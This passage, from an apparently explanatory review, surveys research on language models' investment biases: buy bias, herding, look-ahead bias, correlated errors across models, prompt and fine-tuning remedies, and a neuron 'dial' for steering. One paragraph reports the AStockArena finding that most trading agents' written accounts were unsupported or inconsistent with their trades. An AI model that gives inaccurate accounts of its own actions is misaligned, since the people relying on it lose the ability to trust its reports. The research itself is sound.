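### Why ignore a trade but copy an opinion?

The most likely reason is that a rating is much easier to use than a trade. An analyst's "buy" is already in the form of the answer the model has to give. To learn from another trader's purchase, a model must work out which signal the trader probably had, combine it with its own, and check how much of that information the price already reflects. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes this reasoning as a basic human ability that AI agents may not have learned in training.

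The notes about herding support this explanation. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 ignored the other traders' purchases, but followed the crowd when a one-sentence note in the prompt told them to. They seem to have followed even the notes that were wrong, so they were not resistant to influence in general.

The models also had different information of their own. In the game, each model had a private signal and knew exactly how reliable it was, which made the calculation easy. In *Fin-Bias*, nearly everything the model knew about the company's current situation came from the analyst who gave the rating, so it had little independent evidence to weigh against the analyst's view.

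The source of an opinion may matter too, since an analyst is a human expert and the other traders in the game were anonymous. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions and told them how a group of experts, friends or other language models had answered. Human experts influenced the models more than other language models did, even though the group's answer was right only half the time and so didn't help in finding the correct one.

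Models can also herd when they see each other's opinions directly. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents took turns choosing and rating items from a shared catalogue, and could see how many earlier agents had recommended each one. The recommendations influenced later choices, and items that were popular early could become more popular as a result. A count of recommendations is closer to an analyst's rating than to a list of trades, because the model doesn't have to infer what the others thought.

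A fairer comparison would give the same models the same information, once as trades and once as opinions. In the trading game, researchers could replace "two traders bought" with "two traders think the share is worth more than its price". If models then herded, the wording would explain much of the difference. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on model traders, notes that no one has yet tested which behaviour would dominate in live markets, where models see both trades and opinions.

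## Do the biases show up in calls on real stocks?

A strong buy bias shows up in calls on real stocks, but the evidence that models follow or oppose trends is weaker. In a nine-month record of live calls, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly recommended buying, whether the market had recently risen or fallen. Such live records are rare. Most tests on real stocks use historical data, so the model's training data may include what happened next.

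### Why historical tests mislead

In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by 318% the day after news of a loan to make drug ingredients for Covid-19. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) reports that when a model was later asked whether this news was good or bad for the share price, it answered "good" with complete confidence. The model would give the same answer whether it had worked out that a loan would help Kodak or had seen reports of the surge in its training text.

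Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o's memory by asking for market figures on particular dates. For dates before its training cutoff in October 2023, its figures for the S&P 500's daily close were off by an average of 0.6% and gave the right direction for 81% of daily moves. For later dates, they were off by an average of 17% and gave the right direction 46% of the time.

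A simple test can also understate how much a model has memorized. GPT-4o gave the right direction for 73% of Apple's monthly price moves when given only the date, and for 84% when also given the two previous month-end prices. Most forecasting prompts include past prices, which may help a model recall the outcome.

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time for quarters both before and after 2010, but 40% of the time for the few quarters after its actual training cutoff.

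Memory also makes a model's mistakes hard to interpret. Suppose a model that knows about the March 2020 market crash is asked for a forecast as of February 2020 and says prices will keep rising. It may be extrapolating or imitating what a forecaster would have said at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of answers can separate these explanations if the model learned the outcome in training. A historical test can therefore exaggerate a model's skill or produce a bias that the model wouldn't show on new data.

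### Hiding names, using new data and recording calls live

Hiding the company name works best when the prompt contains little else that could identify the company, for example only 12 weekly returns, and less well with text. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a transcript without names, places, dates or figures. It also recognized the company in every anonymous transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

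Removing company names also changes the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study by Glasserman and Lin in which trading on GPT-3.5's readings of news headlines earned better returns when the company names were removed, even for dates covered by the model's training data. The model's general leaning for or against each company seems to have hurt its readings more than its memory helped them.

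Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing models on data from after their knowledge cutoffs. The same survey describes *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios (a measure of return relative to risk) of model-based trading agents fell by 51 to 62% after their models' cutoffs. Different market conditions may explain part of the fall. Cutoffs can be uncertain, but for six models from 2026, knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their makers stated, which is harmless if a test begins after the stated date.

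However, a short test on new data isn't enough to show that a long historical test is sound. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a large drop in accuracy can easily go unnoticed when there are few new observations. This matters less for Chen and colleagues' check on extrapolation, which compared GPT-4o's lean, not its accuracy, before and after the cutoff.

Another remedy for look-ahead bias is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. One such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. So at least 54 to 62% of the ordinary models' Sharpe ratios didn't depend on look-ahead bias.

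Recording calls live is the safest method because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model answers. But it is slow, and a year of calls may include only one crash.

### Nine months of live calls

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from 17 February to 24 November 2026. The table shows how often each model chose "buy" over "sell". The last two columns split the calls by whether the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen over roughly the previous 20 trading days.

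| Model | Buy calls | Sell calls | Buy share | Buy share when market hadn't fallen | Buy share after a market fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,089 | 20 | 98.2% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini | 627 | 58 | 91.5% | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 541 | 205 | 72.5% | 82% | 68% |

The buy shares leave out "hold" answers, which Zhang didn't count as calls. In the period covered by the last two columns, Claude made a buy or sell call in only about a quarter of the possible cases, presumably because it said "hold" in most of the others. Its 98% buy share therefore means that it almost never recommended selling, though it usually didn't recommend buying either.

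A high buy share isn't necessarily an error. The stocks in the record rose over the next 20 days 53% of the time when the market hadn't fallen and 62% of the time when it had. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a stock would be right most often by always choosing "buy".

Claude and Gemini's poor choices in calm markets (Zhang's term for dates when the index hadn't fallen) are the stronger sign of a problem. Claude's calls were right 48% of the time and Gemini's 50%, less often than if they had said "buy" on every stock. DeepSeek's calls were right 56% of the time. After a market fall, all three models were right between 62% and 64% of the time, about as often as stocks rose.

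The models weren't unusual in rarely choosing "sell". Zhang's own calls, which are in the same record, consist of 830 buys and 3 sells.

The record is limited to one person's system, and Zhang chose the stocks and added some during the year. All of them are large companies that still exist, which may make the results look better than they would on a broader list. The period includes only one major sell-off, in October and November. Zhang produced Claude's calls for the last two days afterwards because its connection had failed, but those calls are too recent to affect the accuracy figures.

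### A steady "buy" can look like either view

Claude's calls on their own would look like momentum-following in calm markets and like contrarian dip-buying after a fall, although its answers barely changed.

The difference between the two buy shares, which avoids this confusion, is 2 percentage points for Claude, 9 for Gemini and 14 for DeepSeek. A positive difference suggests momentum-following, so Gemini and DeepSeek leaned somewhat towards momentum.

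This pattern remains when we count "hold" answers. After a market fall, DeepSeek recommended buying in about 10% of all possible cases, down from 16% in calm markets. Gemini's rate fell from 17% to 12%, while Claude's stayed at about 26%.

These comparisons cover only the first weeks of the autumn sell-off, because Zhang needed 20 days of later prices to score each call. From 7 October to 20 November, the Nasdaq-100 fell by 19.7% and Nvidia by 47.1%. DeepSeek's totals imply that only about half of its calls missing from the comparisons, most of which came from the final weeks, were buys. For Claude, the share was still about 94%.

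DeepSeek therefore became much less likely to buy as the market fell, but extrapolation may not be the reason. Falling markets usually come with bad news, which can justify selling whether or not a model extrapolates from trends. DeepSeek's sells also seem to have had some predictive value. When they made up a larger share of its calls, the Nasdaq-100 did worse over the next 20 days, even after Zhang controlled for the index's recent return. Sells that only followed the market's recent direction would not have predicted returns after that control. The result is borderline, since DeepSeek typically made only four calls a day and Zhang ran six tests of this kind.

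The comparison also uses the market's recent return, while momentum and contrarian views usually concern the stock's own return, which can be positive even when the market falls. A more precise test would compare calls made on the same day about stocks that had recently risen and stocks that had recently fallen, so that general market news would affect both groups.

### Three models, about one vote

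An investor might ask three models for advice, hoping each will catch the others' mistakes. This works best if their errors are independent. In Zhang's record, all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. They all chose "buy" in 97 of 100 cases in calm markets (97.0%) and 65 of 68 cases after a fall (95.6%).

The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so they were almost always right or wrong together. Zhang converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters. If three votes each have a variance of v and a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of v(1 + 2ρ)/3. The average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives:

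n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03

So the three models were worth little more than one. They were right 60.1% of the time on average. If p is that average, the majority of three independent models would have been right this often:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 64.9%

The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model.

But the correlation is weak evidence that the models reason alike. If three models all output "buy", they must all be right or all be wrong, whatever their reasons. Three models that always output "buy" would have an error correlation of exactly 1, even if they had nothing else in common. Most of the 0.96 therefore comes from the buy bias. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance if each model kept its usual share of buys, averaged 0.64. This suggests some agreement beyond chance, but that figure depends on very few sells.

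Ross and colleagues found a weaker correlation between models in an experiment that varied the evidence much more. Seven models decided how to trade in 64 invented scenarios, which differed in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between price and fair value. The researchers removed each model's usual response to that gap and compared what was left across models. Their figures imply an average correlation of about 0.5, so three models would count as about 1.5 independent voters.

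The correlation was higher between more capable models, but models from the same company weren't significantly more alike than others. There were only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the relationship with capability is less certain than its low p-values suggest. Some of the remaining similarity could come from a shared response to price trends, which the researchers didn't measure separately.

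If many investors rely on similar advice, they may make similar trades. *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), a CFA Institute opinion article, cites research by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh, who found that investors increasingly traded in the same direction after ChatGPT's release.

### Apple, Microsoft and other favourites

Zhang chose the stocks in advance, but people also ask models which stocks to buy. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi and colleagues asked seven models 16,200 questions about what to invest in, five times each. The questions covered stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings, and varied details such as budget, time horizon and risk tolerance.

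The stock recommendations were highly concentrated, with an average Gini index of 0.95. The index is 0 if every stock gets the same amount and close to 1 if one stock gets nearly everything. The result is less extreme than it sounds, because an index fund that weights companies by market value also puts most of its money into a small share of them.

Microsoft was among the top three stocks for all seven models, and Apple was among the top two for all except Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen-Plus put 32% of the money it allocated to stocks into Apple, far more than Apple's share of the US market. GPT-4o usually named three or four stocks, and about 83% of its answers included Microsoft.

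Beyond these favourites, the models' lists had less in common. Gemini 1.5 Flash named 278 different stocks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961. The highest overlap between any two models was 0.39, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

A preference for Apple can be mistaken for a view about price trends. Apple became so large because its shares rose for many years, so a model that recommends famous companies will often recommend past winners. To tell the two apart, testers would need to check whether the model recommends Apple less after its shares fall. The preference fits the firmer views about large companies that some models showed in balanced prompts.

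Giving a model different investing styles and pooling its picks may not change the resulting portfolio much. *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?*, a summary on the trading research website Quantpedia, describes an experiment by Steven Edwards. He wrote 100 investor personas for GPT-4o, including value, growth, momentum and contrarian investors, and asked each to pick 50 US stocks. He then combined the 50 most frequently named stocks into one portfolio. A single request without a persona produced a portfolio with 46 of the same 50 stocks. Using only 25 personas reproduced about 88% of the full group's portfolio.

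This doesn't prove that the momentum and contrarian personas chose the same stocks. Together, the personas named 1,059 stocks, so they differed considerably in their less common picks. Selecting the most frequently named stocks removes most of those differences. The personas also chose from memory, without the recent prices that a momentum or contrarian investor would need. Comparing the two groups' lists directly, with current prices in the prompt, would be a better test.

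### What live trading records can show

Models that trade have to respond to every price move, so their records could be more informative than single recommendations. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, in which the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models received current and past prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. They could go long to bet on a rise or short to bet on a fall.

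The models took different positions even though they received the same market data and instructions. AI World reported that Grok and Gemini tended to go short, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly long. Claude's tendency to go long resembles its buy bias in Zhang's record. But a model's overall tendency doesn't show how it responds to price moves, because a trend-follower would be short for most of a falling market, as would a model biased toward shorting.

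The contest was also too short to show a lasting difference between models. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) mentions Nof1's own warning that the results depended on the prompt and had limited statistical power.

Evidence from stock markets is thin as well. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by Cataneo, which found that agents trading Brazilian shares behaved differently depending on which company made the model. The evidence was strongest for differences in how often the agents traded, which isn't a momentum or contrarian preference.

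*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days in live stock and prediction markets. The agents relied on past price trends, news and their own earlier allocations, so a purchase after a price rise is weak evidence that the rise caused the purchase.

The agents' written reasons may not show whether they have these biases either. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade live in mainland China's stock market and checked whether each trade was accurately reported, supported by the available evidence and consistent with the account. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% failed at least one check, and the most common problem was a lack of supporting evidence. The failure rate ranged from 52% for the best model to 91% for the worst.

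A more reliable method would be to rerun a recorded decision with the recent price move reversed and all other information unchanged. If the model then switched from buying to selling, the price move must have affected the decision. Researchers would need to repeat each version many times to rule out chance.

### A bias can make or lose money

The same buy calls can produce a gain or a loss, depending on how an investor uses them. In Zhang's record, counting a sell call as a gain if the stock fell, Claude's calls gained 1.8% on average over the next 20 days, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's each gained 3.2%. All three models mostly chose stocks that moved more than the market. Adjusted for this, the average gains were between 1.2% and 2.0%, and none was clearly different from zero in Zhang's main test.

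Zhang then simulated an investor who bought $500,000 of stock on each of Claude's buy calls and never sold. This investor spent $544 million and lost $64 million, or 12%. The 20-day scores had looked better because they left out the most recent calls and any price changes after 20 days, whereas this investor held every stock through the sell-off. With a limit of five open purchases per stock, the same calls led to a loss of 0.8% of the money spent.

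Zhang tested another trading rule, which bought stocks on a combined signal from the three models and sold them when DeepSeek's call was "sell". It made $5.0 million on $36 million of purchases, but the stocks other than Micron and AMD lost money overall. Zhang developed the rule on the same data used to test it. The stocks the rule sold fell over the next 20 days 58.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% for random stocks on the same dates, a difference that could be due to chance.

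A preference for famous companies can be profitable too. When weighted by market value, the portfolio from Edwards's personas returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. The test started after GPT-4o's cutoff, so memory of the outcomes doesn't explain the result. Edwards thinks the portfolio did well most likely because it held many large technology stocks during a boom in AI shares. About 10 percentage points of the annual return remained after he controlled for momentum and five other common influences on returns, but we can't tell from one boom whether the model picked stocks well.

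Large losses are equally poor evidence of a particular bias. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances in Alpha Arena. Claude, which was mostly long, lost 42% of its money, and Gemini, which leaned short, lost 46%. They traded the same cryptocurrencies over the same 17 days, so the size and timing of their bets must have mattered as well as the direction.

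In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), 3,505 agents traded their users' real money in a market for 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies based largely on internet jokes. All used Qwen3-235B, which had the largest contrarian lead on balanced prompts. Over 21 days, the agents showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. Contrarians, trend-followers and traders with no consistent view could all get this result, so it doesn't show whether the agents had either bias.

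## Where do these biases come from, and can they be changed?

Nobody has traced an investment bias in a language model to a particular part of its training. The best-tested explanation for extrapolation is that models tend to continue recent patterns in numbers of any kind, but this doesn't explain where that tendency comes from. Other proposed causes, such as human feedback or the financial writing and heavier coverage of large firms in training data, are still mostly conjecture.

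Researchers have had more success changing the biases. The best prompts reduced extrapolation by roughly a third, and further training reversed it. Shifting a single number inside a model removed its overall lean towards buying.

### Financial writing

Companies build a chatbot in two main stages. The first, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token. The second, often called alignment, uses sample answers and people's judgements of the model's replies to teach it to behave as an assistant. Gao and colleagues trace extrapolation first to pretraining, because financial writing often projects trends forward.

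Chen and colleagues note that a model could instead have learned to predict reversals from its training text, since two well-known papers on short-term reversals have more than 6,000 citations between them. Neither team tested the explanation directly, which would require training otherwise identical models with and without the trend-projecting text.

Gao and colleagues also argue that the bias must be in the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) because prompts don't remove it. But everything a model learns is in its parameters, whichever stage of training it came from, so this doesn't identify the source of the bias.

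*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. It separates three possible sources of 32 cognitive biases: pretraining, the example instructions used in later training, and chance differences between training runs. To measure the role of chance, the researchers trained the same pretrained models on the same instructions several times with different random seeds. They conclude that the biases begin in pretraining and that later training modifies them. This fits the idea that extrapolation comes from pretraining, but the evidence is indirect because the study covered cognitive biases in general rather than stock forecasts.

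### Coverage of large companies

Lee and colleagues attributed some models' firmer views on large companies to the amount of text about those companies. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* gives a similar reason for models' preference for famous stocks. It also suggests that the preference could reinforce itself, because a company that gains investment from recommendations becomes more visible, and later models may then recommend it even more. Both explanations are conjectures, since neither team measured how much text about each company the models were trained on.

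*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) examines one step in this argument, using company characteristics such as size and investor attention to explain how well models answer financial questions. But a model can know more about a company without favouring it.

Heavy coverage in the training data may not be the only reason models favour a stock, since thin coverage can apparently make them more optimistic too. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes research by Cao, Wang and Xiang in which US-trained models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, apparently because of gaps in their training data.

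Park and colleagues tested the role of company names more directly. In one version of their balanced prompts, they removed the name and ticker and told the model to judge only the financial evidence. Llama 4 Scout's signed preference score, which runs from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy), dropped from +0.62 to zero, as it would if its buy bias came from familiarity with the companies. But Qwen3-8B's score only fell from +0.58 to +0.40, and Mistral-24B's rose from −0.03 to +0.65. Names therefore seem to affect models differently, although the added instruction may explain part of the change.

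### A general habit of continuing patterns

This explanation has the most experimental support, mainly from tests by Chen and colleagues. GPT-4o kept extrapolating about as strongly when they relabelled returns as cash flows and when they varied the persistence of simulated returns. The tendency might come from pretraining, because continuing a pattern is often a good way to predict the next token, but nobody has tested this.

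The strength of this bias varies by model. The larger models that Bini and colleagues tested gave past values about the right weight when forecasting one step ahead. The researchers conjecture that more training data and computing power help a model recognize the true statistical pattern.

### Human feedback

During alignment, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Gao and colleagues suggest that if these people expect trends to continue, they may reward answers that extrapolate from past trends. Bini and colleagues think human feedback may also explain why newer and larger models have more human-like preferences.

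Neither team tested the effect of feedback. All 12 models that Bini and colleagues studied had been trained with it, so there were no models without it for comparison. Some developers publish both the pre-alignment and post-alignment versions of their open-weight models. Giving both versions the same table of returns would show whether alignment strengthens extrapolation.

None of these four explanations directly accounts for the contrarian lead on balanced prompts, and extrapolative financial writing would produce the opposite bias. The lead may exist because people reward answers that warn against chasing a rising price, but there is no evidence for this yet.

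### Prompts reduce extrapolation but don't remove it

Chen and colleagues tried four additions to their question about the stock market's next six months. The table shows the weights GPT-4o gave to past returns with each addition. The last column is the sum of the weights for all 12 months.

| Addition to the prompt | Weight on last month | Total weight on 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 40.2 |
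| Think step by step | 9.1 | 37.2 |
| Analyse the data and consider a suitable model | 7.6 | 37.6 |
| Avoid human biases | 9.7 | 32.7 |
| Summary of research on extrapolation | 6.2 | 30.7 |

The research summary worked best. The researchers had GPT-4o reflect on Greenwood and Shleifer's findings about investor expectations and use them to write a new prompt, which reduced the weight on last month by 32% and the total weight by 24%. The general warning about human biases slightly increased the weight on last month but reduced the total by 19%.

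Even the best prompt left a large error, because the correct weights were close to zero. Part of the improvement may have come from the prompt's hint that the recent pattern could reverse.

Adding a summary of research on over-optimistic forecasts to the prompt did not reduce GPT-4o's optimism about individual stocks. Its average forecast was 0.61 percentage points a month above the historical average with the original prompt and 0.74 points above it with the summary.

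Gao and colleagues tried two prompts on Qwen3-32B. Telling the model to be "a sophisticated rational investor" increased its weight on last month's return from 0.394 to 0.430. A paragraph defining extrapolation bias, with an instruction to avoid it, reduced the weight to 0.234, 41% below the original 0.394.

In simulated series, however, this warning reduced Qwen's overreaction least where the overreaction was greatest. A negative coefficient indicates overreaction, meaning that outcomes tend to fall short after Qwen raises a forecast. At zero persistence, where the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, the coefficient barely changed, from −0.456 to −0.438. At a persistence of 1, where the latest value is the best forecast, it improved from −0.260 to −0.150. The warning doesn't seem to have helped Qwen recognize when a pattern would last.

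Bini and colleagues tested prompts on psychology questions rather than return forecasts. They asked 12 models to answer as a rational investor who uses expected utility, weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for questions about preferences and 3.3 points for questions about beliefs, though the second result was only weakly significant.

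Longer prompts did no better. On three questions about risky choices, adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not reduce bias. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's research on human choices, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information. The detailed description of human choices may also have led the models to imitate those choices. The summary that helped GPT-4o forecast the market was shorter and included a specific alternative to consider.

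### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on sequences of past data paired with forecasts better than the model's own. Updating all 32 billion parameters would have taken a lot of computing power and could have damaged the model's other abilities, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

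Inside the model, large tables of parameters called matrices transform lists of numbers. If W is one of these matrices and x is its input, the usual output is Wx. LoRA changes this to:

output = Wx + BAx

A and B are much smaller matrices than W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it has 25 million parameters. If A has 16 rows and 5,000 columns, and B has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, together they have 160,000 parameters, or 0.64% as many as W.

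B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B. Afterwards, developers can add the product BA to W, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. Training cost a few hundred dollars in total.

### Learning from simulated series

For the simulated series, Gao and colleagues knew the best possible forecast and used it as the training target. For example, if persistence is 0.4 and the latest value is 20, the target is 8, whatever the next value turns out to be. They created 128 training series at each of six levels of persistence, giving about 30,000 examples, and tested the model on new series.

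The overreaction coefficient went from −0.456 to −0.073 at zero persistence, and from −0.260 to −0.027 at a persistence of 1. None of the six coefficients was still distinguishable from zero.

This measure probably overstates the improvement. It depends on how much Qwen revised its forecast of a value between one round and the next, and Qwen's earlier forecasts remained poor. At zero persistence, its forecasts two steps ahead averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.1, although the right answer was always 0. Erratic early forecasts make the revisions larger and push the coefficient towards zero. If all the forecasts had been unrelated random numbers with the same spreads, the coefficient would have been about −0.10.

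The spread of the one-step forecasts is better evidence that training worked. If persistence is ρ and the random shocks have a standard deviation of 20, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of 20ρ / √(1 − ρ²). The table compares this with the standard deviation of Qwen's forecasts.

| Persistence | Best forecasts | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
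| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before training, Qwen's forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves. After training, their spread was close to correct at most levels of persistence. Qwen seems to have learned to judge persistence from the past values, because making every forecast smaller would not have produced the right spread at both high and low persistence. But the test series used the same six persistence levels and shock size as the training series, so we don't know how well this would work on other kinds of data.

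### Learning from stock returns

Nobody knows the best possible forecast of a stock's return, so Gao and colleagues used the actual return in the following month as the target. They fine-tuned Qwen on returns from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 2016 to 2024, so the fine-tuning used no returns from the test years.

The table shows the weights Qwen gave to the four most recent months. The last column shows how those months were related to the actual return in the following month.

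| Past return | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Two months ago | 0.111 | −0.062 | −0.020 |
| Three months ago | 0.035 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
| Four months ago | 0.038 | −0.022 | −0.017 |

After training, if a stock had gained 10 percentage points more last month, Qwen's forecast was 1.2 points lower.

### Did training remove the bias or reverse it?

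Training shrank the gap between Qwen's weight on last month's return and the weight in the actual returns from 0.44 to 0.07. But the trained model expected reversals two and a half times as strong as those that occurred. Its weight of −0.120 is too contrarian even allowing for uncertainty in the actual relation, whose 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to zero.

Training also introduced an optimistic bias. The trained model's forecasts averaged 2.9% a month, compared with 1.1% for both the original forecasts and the actual returns.

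After training, each extra point in the model's forecast went with an actual return 0.14 points higher, compared with 0.07 points lower before training. The figure would be 1 if the forecasts were well calibrated, so the trained model still greatly exaggerated differences in returns. Its forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

Even this small success may be overstated, because the comparison adjusts for each company's average return over the whole test period, which a forecaster couldn't have known in advance. When Gao and colleagues dropped this adjustment for their two alternative prompts, the relation between forecasts and actual returns shrank by more than half. They don't report the same check for the trained model.

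The training data may explain the contrarian lean. The simulated examples covered six levels of persistence, so Qwen had to work out the right forecast from each series. The stock examples came from one period, which included the end of the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2009 rebound. A model could do well on those examples by learning that recent winners usually fall back, without learning to recognize when they don't.

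Learning to expect reversals happened to suit the test period, when monthly returns also reversed slightly. In a period of strong momentum, it would make the forecasts worse. Researchers could check how much this bias depends on the training period by training separate copies of the model on different decades. They could also test the copy trained on simulated series on real stock returns, since it never learned from a particular market.

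### Finding one neuron that shifts the balance

Park and colleagues changed a model's tendency to buy or sell without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. Their "investment-bias dial" adds a fixed amount to a single neuron, which here means one of the thousands of intermediate numbers that each layer of a model calculates for every token:

new value = usual value + Δ

The researchers choose Δ and apply it at every token of the prompt and the answer. They measure the effect with the signed score on balanced prompts.

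They shortlisted neurons by calculating how much a small change in each one would widen or narrow the gap between the model's scores for "buy" and "sell". They then divided the 427 stocks into two groups. On one group, they found the values of Δ that produced a range of target scores, and on the other, they checked how close the same values came to those targets. They chose the neuron with the smallest typical error and recalculated its settings using all the stocks.

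In Qwen3-8B, the chosen neuron missed its targets by about 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1. The next-best neuron missed by only 0.05, so the chosen one was not a unique "buy neuron". Controlling a bias through one neuron also doesn't show that the bias originated there.

### What the dial changed

The score moved steadily in one direction as Δ increased in all five models. In four of them, changing Δ could move the score almost all the way from −1 to +1. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which reasons before answering and sometimes still reached opposite decisions on different prompts at extreme values of Δ.

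The table compares the dial, set to a target of zero, with two prompts. One told the model what its measured bias was, or that it had no strong bias if it was already balanced. The other gave it the role of a systematic analyst with no preference for buying or selling.

| Model | Original score | Told about its bias | Analyst role | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.27 | −0.01 |
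| Llama 4 Scout | +0.62 | −0.55 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.10 | +0.67 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 | +0.86 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.03 | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.03 |

The prompts had erratic effects. Mistral-24B was almost perfectly balanced initially, but bought every time when told about its lack of bias. Gemma 4 12B and Mistral-24B needed no adjustment, so the dial left them unchanged. The comparison gives the dial an advantage, because the researchers tuned the dial, but not the prompts, to produce a score of zero on this test.

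Nearly all of the changed decisions in Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout must have gone from "buy" to "sell". Moving Qwen's score from +0.58 to −0.01 requires changing at least 29% of its decisions, and the dial changed 30% of them. In DeepSeek-R1-14B, changing about 4% would have been enough to produce the shift in its score, but the dial changed 21%. Most of those changes cancelled out, so DeepSeek's overall score doesn't show how many decisions about individual stocks changed.

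### Checking for side effects

A model could reach a score of zero by ignoring the evidence and answering at random. Park and colleagues ruled this out by varying the mix of buy and sell arguments. The dial changed the mix at which each model was evenly split between buying and selling, but barely changed how strongly the model responded to extra arguments. In Qwen3-8B, it removed a starting preference for buying of about 3.5 to 1.

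The researchers also ran seven tests of general knowledge, mathematics, reading and finance, with the dial set to sell-leaning, neutral and buy-leaning scores. The largest drop was 1.6 percentage points, and none of the drops remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Small losses are still possible, because the uncertainty ranges included drops of up to about 3.2 points.

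The dial can also influence what a model reads. In another test, Qwen3-8B searched transcripts of companies' earnings calls, chose passages to open and wrote an investment memo. With the dial set to neutral, its searches emphasized possible bad news 88% more than before, and the passages it opened emphasized it 41% more. But the researchers had to recalibrate the dial for this task, to three times the value of Δ used for balanced prompts, so a setting that makes a model neutral in one task may leave it biased in another.

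### A neutral model can still be contrarian

The dial controls how often a model buys overall, not whether it prefers momentum or contrarian arguments. Suppose a model buys 95% of the time when the contrarian argument supports buying and 80% of the time when the momentum argument does, a contrarian lead of 0.15. If the dial divides both odds of buying by the same number, chosen so that the model buys half the time overall, the rates become about 69% and 31%.

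The model's overall score is now zero, but its contrarian lead has risen to 0.37 because the strong buy bias had hidden part of the preference. Park and colleagues did not test the dial on momentum and contrarian arguments, so this example only illustrates what could happen.

### Why neutral advice may not be the best advice

Park and colleagues define neutral as making equal numbers of buy and sell decisions on balanced prompts, and acknowledge that this need not be the best policy. The arguments in these prompts cancel out, but other information about shares still matters. For example, more than half of the monthly stock returns in Gao and colleagues' test data were positive.

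A forecaster forced to choose with no other useful information should therefore buy every time, which would give a score of +1. Adjusting the model to score zero would make it choose "sell" in half of those cases.

The right lean also depends on the investor. Someone saving for retirement over 30 years may reasonably want a model that buys unless there is a strong reason not to. A fund that looks for overpriced shares to sell short may want the opposite.

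## What can a model's answers tell us about human investors?

A model's answers can suggest ideas to test on people, and they reproduce some of the average differences between groups of investors. But the answers are a poor guide to how much individuals vary or how people react when something changes.

Much of the research on investment biases doesn't depend on whether models resemble human investors. If people act on a model's advice, its buy bias is worth measuring whether or not human investors share it. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-4o's forecasts for this reason, and warn that a human-like bias doesn't mean the model thinks as people do. But other researchers use models as substitutes for people in surveys and experiments, where every difference between the two is a source of error.

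### The case for simulated investors

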